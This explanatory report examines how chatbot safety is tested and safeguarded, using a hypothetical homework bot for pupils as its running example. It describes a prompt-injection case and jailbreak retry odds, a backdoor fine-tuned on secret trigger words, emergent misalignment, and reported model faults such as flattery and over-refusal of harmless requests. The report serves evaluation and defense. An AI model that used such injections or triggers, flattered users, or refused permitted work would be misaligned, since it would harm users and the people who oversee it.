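OpenAI added separate tests for users under 18 in the August update. They cover subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm and access to age-restricted goods, and some of the prompts are adversarial. OpenAI runs them with its protections for teenagers switched on. According to the Astra card, the new model did better than Sol in all six categories, and the eating disorders category had some of the largest gains. These tests are closer to the homework company's problem than a general test is, but the company would still have to check whether its own product applies the same protections.

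In the same card, OpenAI reports significant gains on conversations where signs of self-harm or violence are spread over several messages. These cases are difficult even though the user isn't trying to trick the model, and they resemble the girl's evening more than a jailbreak does.

OpenAI tested for jailbreaks with a fixed list of attacks and with automated attackers that change their approach after each answer. Half the attacks on the list came from an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than familiar tricks. With the adaptive attackers, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Security needs this worst-case measurement because an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

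### Posing as a teenager

Outsiders can also test a product without its developer's help. A researcher might open an account on the homework bot as a 13-year-old, send a prepared list of messages about dieting, drugs or self-harm, and have several people label the replies. This tests the finished product, including its age checks, filters and system prompt, while most developers' tests cover only part of that. The audit can also reveal whether the bot accepts a false age or ignores a stated one.

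The share of harmful replies in such an audit depends on which prompts are on the list. A direct request for a 500-calorie diet plan tests whether the bot refuses, while a mention of feeling dizzy tests whether it recognizes a warning sign. If half the replies to 60 hard prompts were harmful, the audit would show that a pupil who asked similar questions could get harmful answers. That may be reason enough to delay a launch, but it would not mean that half of all teenagers' chats include harmful replies.

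The audit should record the date, the account settings and the full conversation, because developers change their products often. If a developer says it has since fixed the fault, the researcher could send the same messages again, several times each, to help distinguish a real fix from an acceptable answer that came up by chance.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the homework company sends its bot 1,000 messages and gets no harmful replies. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the company would still get no harmful replies 37 per cent of the time. The probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so statisticians call 0.3 per cent the upper 95 per cent bound. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound.

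At a rate of 0.3 per cent, 10 million conversations would include 30,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. By the same calculation, its true failure rate on such requests could be as high as 1 per cent.

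The bound is weaker for small groups of messages. If only 20 of the company's 1,000 messages concern eating, finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent on that subject. Repeating prompts doesn't fully solve this. A hundred prompts sent ten times each produce 1,000 answers but cover only a hundred situations, and a pupil may bring up one that wasn't tested.

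All of this assumes that the test resembles real use. If the company's staff wrote the messages in tidy English, the 0.3 per cent applies only to messages like those. A fifteen-year-old who types in slang might see a higher failure rate. A test full of hard cases can overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. Sol's failure rate of about 7 per cent on self-harm can't be multiplied by the number of people who use ChatGPT, because OpenAI picked those conversations for their difficulty.

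### Who decides what is harmful

Perspective's definition of toxicity refers to what would make people leave a conversation, but people leave for different reasons. Suppose a pupil who is fasting for Ramadan asks the homework bot how to stay alert in class, and the bot tells him that skipping meals is unhealthy. Some raters might call this sensible and others disrespectful to his religion. If 80 of 100 raters accept the reply, a majority vote records no violation. If the other 20 include most of the Muslim raters, the vote hides the objection of the people who best understand his situation.

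A company can instead record every rater's opinion and report the spread for each group. It still has to choose and defend a rule for deciding what to do with the reply. More raters would give a better estimate of how opinion divides but would not settle whose opinion should count.

Specialists disagree too. Some chatbots suggest that people who want to hurt themselves hold an ice cube instead. Anthropic counts this against a model, because clinicians dispute the method and research has not shown that it meaningfully reduces self-harm. The same reply would score better on a benchmark whose makers accepted the method. A drug worker might also approve of the advice on safer injecting that Anthropic's graders marked as a failure. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test conservatively, to see more of the ways a model can go wrong. This is useful for finding faults, but it means the failure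 rate depends partly on how strict the grader is.

Whether an answer is acceptable can also depend on context. In some of Anthropic's conversations about child safety, users claimed an academic or protective purpose and the model gave specific details about how abusers groom children. Anthropic regards this as a weakness, but says the answers would not meaningfully help an abuser because protective literature is equally detailed. A teacher on a safeguarding course might need those details, while a bot for 13-year-olds could reasonably have a stricter rule.

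Testing in several languages helps, but an average score can hide poor results in one of them. If a model gave acceptable answers 99 per cent of the time in six languages and 70 per cent of the time in a seventh, its average would still be about 95 per cent. A company whose pupils speak the seventh language at home would need the score for each language. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning when the questions were in a regional dialect. The test did not measure safety, but a model that misunderstands a dialect may also fail to recognise when someone writing in it needs help.

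The judge model may also mislabel answers. MLCommons uses a combination of models to label them, since people could hardly read tens of thousands of answers for every product. Suppose a judge model catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are violations, it flags 90 of them, along with 198 acceptable answers. The reported violation rate is then 2.9 per cent, almost three times the true rate of 1 per cent, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are acceptable.

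This problem grows as products improve. Under AILuminate's rules, a product is "Excellent" only if fewer than 0.1 per cent of its answers contain violations, so a perfect product could miss that grade if the judge wrongly flags just one answer in 1,000. To check the judge, a company can have people label a random sample of the answers, including ones the judge passed, because reading only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not missed violations.

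Using related models in several roles creates another difficulty. In Anthropic's conversation tests, one Claude model plays the user while another is tested. A Claude model also grades some other tests, such as one on political even-handedness. If models from the same family share a blind spot, the simulated user may never raise the subject and the grader may not notice the fault. Anthropic's policy experts therefore read transcripts as well as scores.

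### Comparing versions and finding what the score misses

Fixed prompts work best for comparisons. If the homework company changes its system prompt, it can send the same messages to the old and new versions and see which answers have become worse, which software engineers call regression testing. Anthropic did something similar before it released Fable 5.1. After its experts saw the model describe self-harm as a source of relief, the company added an instruction to the claude.ai system prompt and found that this partly corrected the fault.

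A comparison still needs a sensible measure, because a perfect score on one kind of question can hide a model's caution on another. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions about social stereotypes, includes a story about a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club. When the story doesn't reveal who was forgetful, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer restrictions) got every question of this kind right. When the story did contain the answer, it got 89.9 per cent right, and it was slightly more likely to say that the answer was unknown when the truth matched a stereotype.

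Scores can also hide differences between answers that all pass. In its summary of a July card, Anthropic describes Opus 5's answers as longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Its successor, Opus 5.5, scored slightly lower on single messages about disordered eating (95.64 per cent against 96.89 per cent on the API). But Anthropic reports that experts who read its longer conversations found the replies shorter and warmer, with fewer unfounded claims about the user's eating and fewer personal figures that could become targets. Shorter replies matter here because someone who has barely eaten for three days may not finish a long answer, even if it is accurate.

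The experts also saw Opus 5.5 judge people's bodies from photographs, and in one case it commented on whether a user's waist was slim enough for modelling. A benchmark of only written questions could not have detected this behaviour. The homework company could add photographs to its next set of prompts, but someone would first have to realise that pupils might upload them.

Even a very good set of prompts tests only the bot's replies. The company could repeat the test a thousand times to confirm that its bot now tells the girl to speak to the school counsellor. To learn whether girls like her go to the counsellor or close the app and skip breakfast again, the company would have to study the people who use the product.

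## Experiments on training and filters

Finding out which safeguard would best protect a girl who has stopped eating requires building two versions of a bot that differ only in their safeguard and sending both the same prompts. Large developers run most of the experiments on training because few other companies can afford to train a model twice, but filters are cheaper to compare.

### From refusing requests to scoring answers

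Developers first trained chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Raters marked refusals as the better answers, and reinforcement learning made the models more likely to refuse. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which gave much of the raters' work to a model that criticised answers according to written principles. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two later methods from OpenAI, where they work. Rule-based rewards split a policy into clauses and give separate feedback on each. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about the written policy before it answers.

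Refusal training makes a model look for signs of bad intent in a request, but wording is a poor guide to intent. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two questions about setting off a firework compound from a distance. Both called for the same technical details, but o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more like a plan. A model trained this way can therefore refuse a curious pupil who words a question clumsily, yet give the details to someone with worse motives who sounds like an engineer.

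Safe-completion training, which OpenAI built into GPT-5 in August 2025, focuses on the answer instead. During fine-tuning, the developer gives a reasoning model a request and the safety rules for that subject, then records its reasoning and answer. A second model removes the unsafe answers. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining examples without the rules in the prompt, so that it learns to apply them from memory. The new model learns to answer harmless requests in full, give only general guidance where details would be dangerous, and decline with a reason and an alternative where no part of the request is safe.

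The reinforcement learning stage scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is h × s. Suppose a pupil who is writing a crime story asks how thieves steal cars. Step-by-step instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which also gives 0.1. A general description of well-known methods might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and its reward of 0.7 pushes the model towards answers like it. Under these rules, the model should decline to give even the general description if the pupil says he wants to steal a neighbour's car.

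Helpfulness also includes supporting the user's wellbeing, so a reply to the girl could receive a high reward without giving tips for getting through lessons on an empty stomach, as long as it took her dizziness seriously and suggested someone she could talk to.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and generated four answers to each. In a controlled experiment, they compared two models with the same design, pretraining data and amount of safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, mostly because an explanation with alternatives is more useful than "I can't help with that". It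 did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime, though its extra failures were probably less serious.

People outside the project then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. In this experiment, the method mainly made answers more helpful and slightly improved safety, although the share of answers that the reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third.

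OpenAI's comparison of two finished products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, shows larger gains. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and by 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 is a more capable model with different training data, so the gains can't all be attributed to the change in safety training. The main test also covered crime, erotic content, hate and private information, but results on these topics don't show how either model would respond to a girl with an eating disorder.

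OpenAI still uses the approach. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scores better on safety than its predecessors, refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgemental warnings. The company has also moved its stricter rules for teenagers into the model's training, and trained Astra to be more cautious with users whom other systems have flagged as high risk.

Other developers also reward both safety and helpfulness, but in different ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that sees the whole conversation, not just the latest message, and training tasks that include both harmful and harmless requests. In an early version, Beam's developers enlarged the teacher, the model that guides the main model's safety training, from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. This reduced the conflict between safety and helpfulness but did not end it. Over-refusal fell by 48.7 per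 cent in relative terms, so a rate of 10 per cent would have dropped to about 5, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell, by 3.1 per cent.

Some models learn to stop reasoning as soon as a request looks risky, and then refuse even when a safe answer exists. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a small model to consider the dangerous interpretations of a request and still reach a safe reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) changes what a model says when it refuses, without changing the decision to refuse. It adjusts the network's internal activity while the model writes, so that the refusal includes an explanation and a constructive alternative.

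Retraining is slow, so a developer may first address a fault by changing the system prompt, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company had already done this in June 2026, when its new models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones, and had left changes to the training for later releases.

### Filters that know categories and filters that read rules

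A classifier can catch harmful content that training did not prevent. Meta's *Llama Guard* classifies the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply counts as criminal planning. The classifier outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", with a code for the category if the content is unsafe. A company can also use the probability that the first word is "unsafe" as a score and set the threshold at which the filter acts.

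To train Llama Guard, Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and their replies using six harmful categories and one safe one. Only 89 prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, compared with 3,915 about planning crimes. After Meta set aside a quarter of the data for testing, about 67 self-harm prompts would have been left for training, which is a small sample of the ways people, especially teenagers, hint that they are in trouble.

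A policy-reading classifier takes a written policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. A company gives the model a policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. In one policy that *CourtGuard* (2026) uses with gpt-oss-safeguard, medical advice gets the label 1 if it mentions neither uncertainty nor a professional, and general educational information gets 0.

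The homework company could write a rule that forbids replies that help a pupil skip meals, set a calorie target or praise a pupil for not eating, but allows facts about nutrition for schoolwork. The classifier would then check the reply about the girl's willpower against that rule. If a school counsellor pointed out that the rule ignored excessive exercise, the company could add a sentence the same day. With a traditional classifier, it would have to collect and label new examples and retrain the model.

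OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls Llama Guard a "prebaked" model because its definitions of harm are built in. The two models differ in degree, since Llama Guard also receives its list of categories as text. Its developers sometimes removed categories during training so that it would judge only by those that remained, and they had some success getting it to apply entirely new policies.

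A model that has been given a rule may still apply it incorrectly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and had to judge a text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent for the same model without the special training, so the training helped considerably. The scores are low partly because a single mistake on any policy counted as a failure. A classifier that applied each of ten policies correctly 93 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48 per cent of the time.

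The written reasoning is useful for finding a badly worded rule, but it can contain invented statements, including some that don't match the policy. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks, and they are also faster.

Models have particular trouble applying policies whose rules have exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers and general models on 1,000 conversations, with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average. A model passed only if it named exactly the rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, passed in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3 per cent when some rules changed the effect of others, and 12.9 per cent when the policy used newly invented concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6, 2.0 and 0.2 per cent in the same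 three conditions.

Zhang and colleagues then asked about one rule at a time and included its exceptions. On policies whose rules affected one another, gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent. The homework company would therefore do better to run several short checks than to paste in its whole safeguarding handbook, although each check adds cost. Some mistakes would remain, because even GPT-5.5 sometimes counted a claim against a chatbot that had only reported or denied it. A filter might therefore flag a reply that warns a pupil against skipping meals.

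Models wrote the conversations and policies in this test, and the experts who checked samples agreed with the labels more than 90 per cent of the time. Some labels may still be wrong, so the test may have marked some correct answers as errors. Faulty labels are less likely to explain the large difference between the two ways of asking, because both used the same cases.

### What a filter finds when harm is rare

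Suppose the homework bot writes a million replies a month and 100 of them are harmful. The company installs a filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. The filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful replies, but it also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged replies are harmful.

The filter isn't faulty; when harm is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms, as it does with the judge models that grade benchmarks. A slightly higher catch rate would help little, since a filter that caught all 100 harmful replies would still raise the same 5,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would help much more, because the filter would then flag about 595 replies, of which nearly one in six would be harmful.

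If the company blocks every flagged reply, pupils lose about 53 harmless answers for each harmful one it stops. That may be acceptable for instructions on making a weapon, where one success could kill people. Blocking flagged replies to questions about food would cut off biology pupils, young athletes and teenagers with diabetes. The girl would also be cut off, and would see an error message when she needed help from a person.

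Human checks avoid some of that damage but take time. At two minutes each, 5,095 flagged replies take about 170 hours to review, which would occupy one person roughly full-time every month. Only one in every 54 of those replies would be harmful, so the reviewer could easily start to skim. A reviewer who reads the girl's conversation the next morning may still be able to alert her school, but the girl will already have read the reply.

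A softer response does less harm when the filter is wrong. The bot could hold back the flagged reply, write another under stricter instructions and mention the school counsellor. Most of the 5,000 pupils with harmless conversations would then see an answer a little more careful than necessary. Adding only a helpline number below the original reply would affect these pupils even less, but it would leave in place the advice about getting through lessons without food.

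The company can also use two filters in a row. OpenAI does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm, with a small, fast classifier that selects relevant content and a slower one that examines it. Suppose the fast filter passes on 99 of the 100 harmful replies and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 20,000. If the slow filter has the same error rates as before, it flags 94 harmful replies and 100 harmless ones. Almost half of the flagged replies are now harmful, but the company misses one more harmful reply than it would with a single filter. The real result would probably be worse, because when one filter misclassifies a reply, the other is likely to do the same.

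Careful filters use a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of the total in some launches. To avoid delays, it sometimes runs the slow check while the user is reading and steps in later if necessary. This works better for a long conversation than for a single dangerous sentence, which the user may read before the check finishes.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

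*XSTest* (2023) is an early test for over-refusal. It consists of a small set of handwritten prompts that may look unsafe but that a model should answer. One might ask how to kill weeds or shoot a portrait in poor light. The paper compares these prompts to the false-alarm tests that a classifier needs alongside tests of what it misses.

Leading models now rarely refuse harmless requests in their developers' own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the model refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, a worse result than 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals occurred mainly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so a pupil asking for homework help on gas attacks in the First World War would be more likely to be refused than the average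 suggests. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic claims one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

A low refusal rate is good only if the model still refuses what it should. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on biological research questions, starting with 15 prompts that any well-trained model ought to refuse. Eight models refused these at least 95 per cent of the time, but another seven refused only 9 to 73 per cent of the time. If one of those seven also answers nearly every legitimate question, that may be because it answers nearly everything. The refusals from Anthropic's models all came from a content filter around the model, so a refusal rate should not be treated as a measure of training alone.

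According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more harmless ones. With a filter, a company can adjust this tradeoff by changing the score at which the filter acts. The settings below are invented, and each applies to the same million replies, of which 100 are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
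|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 95 | 5,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 20,000 |

Moving from lenient to medium catches 15 more harmful replies but adds 4,000 false alarms, or about 267 for each additional catch. Moving from medium to strict catches only four more and adds 3,750 false alarms for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed reply could cause and on what happens to a pupil whose harmless reply the filter flags. Anthropic accepted extra false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model was more capable at hacking, the company kept a wide safety margin in its cybersecurity filters, although it had reduced their false alarms since Fable 5.

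### Safeguards that weaken by accident

A model can pass every test and later become less safe without being attacked. This could happen if the homework company fine-tuned its rented model on thousands of good physics explanations and essay comments. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a nearly identical hypothetical case, in which the owner of an educational chatbot for high school students trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions.

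The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, going through each collection once. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' rules prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst grade.

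| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of very harmful answers rose from about 18 to 105 out of 330. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its earlier safety training as it learns new material, or that the new examples may make it favour helpfulness over caution. Larger adjustments at each training step generally made the damage worse. The damage also varied by category. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the weakest categories, so a company that retested only for violence could miss much of the damage.

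Mixing safety examples into the new training data helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 250 harmful requests with suitable refusals to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. With 500 it was 19.7 per cent, and with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent, still about four times the original rate. They recommend testing again after fine-tuning and withholding any model that fails. That advice applies to the homework bot whatever model it uses, but these figures come from 2023 models and can't be used to predict the damage to a current one. The 330 instructions are also direct requests for harm, so the company would need separate tests for pupils like the girl.

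Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can also make it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure computer code could also start to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Suppose the homework company fine-tunes its bot for economics lessons on posts from an investment forum, and many of the posts recommend reckless bets. The company might expect bad advice about shares but not think to check how the bot now talks to a lonely pupil.

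*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, by training it on data containing risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

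The paper also tests a repair called activation steering. This method identifies a pattern linked to honesty in the original model's internal activity, then shifts the damaged model's activity towards that pattern as it generates text. Two versions raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above its starting level, but reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent. A company that checked only honesty would have missed the remaining misaligned answers and thought the model fully repaired.

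The damage is hard to predict because it varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found that none gave clearly better alignment once the model had learned the narrow task equally well. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. If that holds up, a company could use this activity to choose its tests. For now, the practical precautions are to inspect the training data for bad advice, even on a narrow subject, and to retest the model on subjects the data never mentions.

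The reward can do damage as well as the examples, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Qi and colleagues also deliberately tried to make the models unsafe. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its rate of very harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. In another experiment, they trained the model to give harmful answers mainly when a request contained a few secret words. The rate of very harmful answers was 63.3 per cent with those words but only 4.2 per cent without them, so a routine check would have found little wrong.

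The same check would still be useful to the homework company. Its physics explanations contain no secret words, and nobody has deliberately hidden the damage they cause, so a test with plain questions can find it.

Filters can likewise help ordinary users even when attackers get past them. If the girl asks once, in her own words, the filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful replies has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a harmful answer. Someone who wants forbidden instructions can keep rewording the request. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer through, he would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. His attempts don't reduce the girl's protection, so removing the filter because he beat it would leave her worse off and let him get the instructions sooner.

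An attacker's failed attempts also help the company detect him. On these figures, he would trigger the filter 19 times on average before getting through, whereas the girl might trigger it once, so the company could slow down or suspend his account before he succeeds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar combination of trained refusals and classifiers during the conversation and checks for abuse afterwards. However, an attacker can spread his attempts over several accounts. A pupil writing about genocide may also trigger the filter repeatedly in one evening, so the company would need someone to read her conversation before locking her out.

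## Red-team exercises on finished products

Experiments on training and filters usually examine one part of a product at a time. Red teams can test the finished product for failures that no benchmark covers. Microsoft has run an AI Red Team since 2018, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that by October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. Some of these products were bare models, and others were complete applications.

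In 2021 the team mainly looked for security flaws in applications. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search chatbot, in February 2023, more and more of the team's operations looked for harmful output, although it kept testing for data theft and other attacks. Before releasing Bing Chat, Microsoft had dozens of specialists spend hundreds of hours studying what attackers could make it do and what regular users might see.

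### How Microsoft describes a failure

Microsoft's team records five things about each failure: the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact. In the worksheet attack, the system is the homework bot and the actor is the worksheet's author. The technique is prompt injection, and the weakness is that the model does not reliably separate instructions from data. The impact is that a stranger gets the boy's data.

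The actor can also be an ordinary user, so the form works for the girl too. Her technique is just to describe how she feels, the weakness might be a system prompt that tells the bot to keep pupils motivated, and the impact could be another day without food. But the form reflects its origins in security. Microsoft's own record of a distressed user lists role-play under "defense evasion", although someone in distress isn't trying to evade anything.

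Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact and working back to how someone could cause it. If the homework company starts with "a pupil comes to harm", it will probably think of the girl. The team also considers what the model can do and where people will use it. For example, hiding instructions in an unusual text encoding achieves little if the model is too small to understand it. The same model can be more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction.

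The red team finds problems but leaves the repairs to the people who build the product.

### Three cases

In one operation, the team tested an application that used AI to process videos and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for handling video and audio. They sent the service a malicious playlist file, which could make it send requests inside its own network and return details of internal resources. In this type of attack, called server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to make requests that the outsider could not make directly.

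Another tester can check the finding by uploading the same file. The flaw's severity depends on what the server can reach, and here an attacker might have gained wider access to the system. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from network resources, so a similar flaw in future should do less damage. The testers could then upload the file again to confirm that the attack no longer worked.

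In the second case, testers held long conversations with chatbots while pretending to be people in distress. One character had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice, and another intended to hurt themselves. Such a test produces a transcript, and someone has to decide whether the replies were acceptable. Bullwinkel and colleagues name poor safety training as the weakness and possible damage to the user's mental health as the impact, but they don't report what the chatbots replied or whether anyone changed them.

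They do describe the guidelines that the team was writing with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. These give testers a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harms at each level of severity. For the girl, a tester using the guidelines might accept a reply that takes her dizziness seriously and directs her to help, rate vague advice about balanced meals as a minor failure, and rate tips for getting through lessons without food as a severe one. The company could respond by rewriting the system prompt or bringing in a counsellor. It would then have to repeat the conversation in several wordings.

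In the third case, testers gave an image generator descriptions of people in everyday situations that didn't mention their gender, such as a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss. Because a single picture of a female secretary and a male boss would prove little, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

If 45 of the 50 secretaries were women, the true share for that prompt would probably be between 78 and 97 per cent, so 50 images are enough to reveal a strong tilt but not to measure it precisely. Bullwinkel and colleagues show four example images without giving totals, so readers can't tell how strong the tilt was.

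The severity also depends on what the company compares the images with. If nine in ten secretaries in a country are women, showing women in 45 of 50 images matches the workforce, but pupils could still learn from them that secretarial work is for women. The paper reports no fix. A developer could add a random gender to prompts that don't mention one, but this might produce historically inaccurate images, such as women as medieval bishops.

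### Why harmful output is harder to assess

Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons why a harmful reply is harder to assess than a traditional software flaw. First, the testers may not know how likely the reply is to recur. If the bot praises the girl's willpower once, it might do so in half of similar conversations or one in a thousand. Repeating her exact words would give an estimate only for those words.

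The testers also may not know the cause. The engineers could trace the video flaw to an old version of FFmpeg, but the compliment might come from the model's training, the system prompt or something the girl said earlier. Without knowing the cause, the testers can't easily predict which other messages will produce the same fault.

Third, people disagree about what counts as harm. Hardly anyone would defend letting strangers explore a company's internal network, but two counsellors might disagree about whether the bot should mention food at all. The company therefore needs a detailed policy before it can grade the transcript.

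The first two difficulties also affect some security problems. A prompt injection can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and engineers may struggle to explain why. In 2023, Microsoft similarly advised testers to try the same attack several times. These difficulties come from using a language model, whereas the disagreement about harm is more specific to output safety.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "Bug Bar" that defines severity levels for both AI security flaws and content problems. A shared scale helps a company decide whether to fix a data leak or a cruel reply first. Somebody still has to decide how severe each kind of reply is, so the disagreement about harm remains.

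### Is harm to an ordinary user worse?

Bullwinkel and colleagues think that the same harmful content is "probably worse" when an ordinary user receives it than when an attacker does, and they complain that most AI safety research assumes an attacker. They offer no data for the comparison, but their reasoning is testable.

The girl's case supports them. She is already unwell, didn't ask for encouragement to fast and may follow the bot's advice. A prankster who tricks the bot into giving the same advice knows what to expect and probably won't follow it. Attackers can also type ordinary questions, so a fault that ordinary questions trigger is open to everyone, not just people who know a jailbreak.

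The claim is weaker when the content endangers people other than the reader. A curious chemistry student who gets a nerve agent recipe from the bot will almost certainly do nothing with it, while someone who spent all night getting around the safeguards is more likely to try making the agent.

The expected number of people who act on harmful content is n × q, where n is the number who receive it and q is the chance that each recipient acts on it. The figures below are invented.

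| Content | Ordinary users | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting tips | 1,000 × 2% = 20 | 50 × 0.1% = 0.05 |
| Weapon recipe | 1,000 × 0.00001% = 0.0001 | 50 × 0.1% = 0.05 |

With these numbers, the fasting tips do 400 times as much harm through ordinary users as through attackers. For the weapon recipe, attackers do 500 times as much harm as ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues are therefore probably right about content that hurts the person who reads it, but not about content that helps the reader hurt others. Red teaming can't measure the real values of q, because a tester who plays the girl doesn't follow the fasting tips.

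### More operations and more outside testers

Microsoft's team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. It had reported about 80 for the whole period from 2021 to October 2024. The number of operations measures the team's effort, not how many faults it found or how many the product teams fixed.

The company's 2026 report describes some repairs in more detail. Developers first tested MAI-Image-1, an image generator, without filters and found that hostile prompts could produce some harmful pictures. They then switched on filters for prompts and images and added more detectors for borderline cases. A separate child safety review found that an innocent prompt, such as one for people jumping on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children even when the user had not mentioned them. The developers considered this a minor risk but made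 the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures.

Staff also reviewed more than 2,000 images from the next version, MAI-Image-2, and found very few that might be harmful. One ambiguous example showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Such images appeared only sporadically, and Microsoft judged the overall risk to be low.

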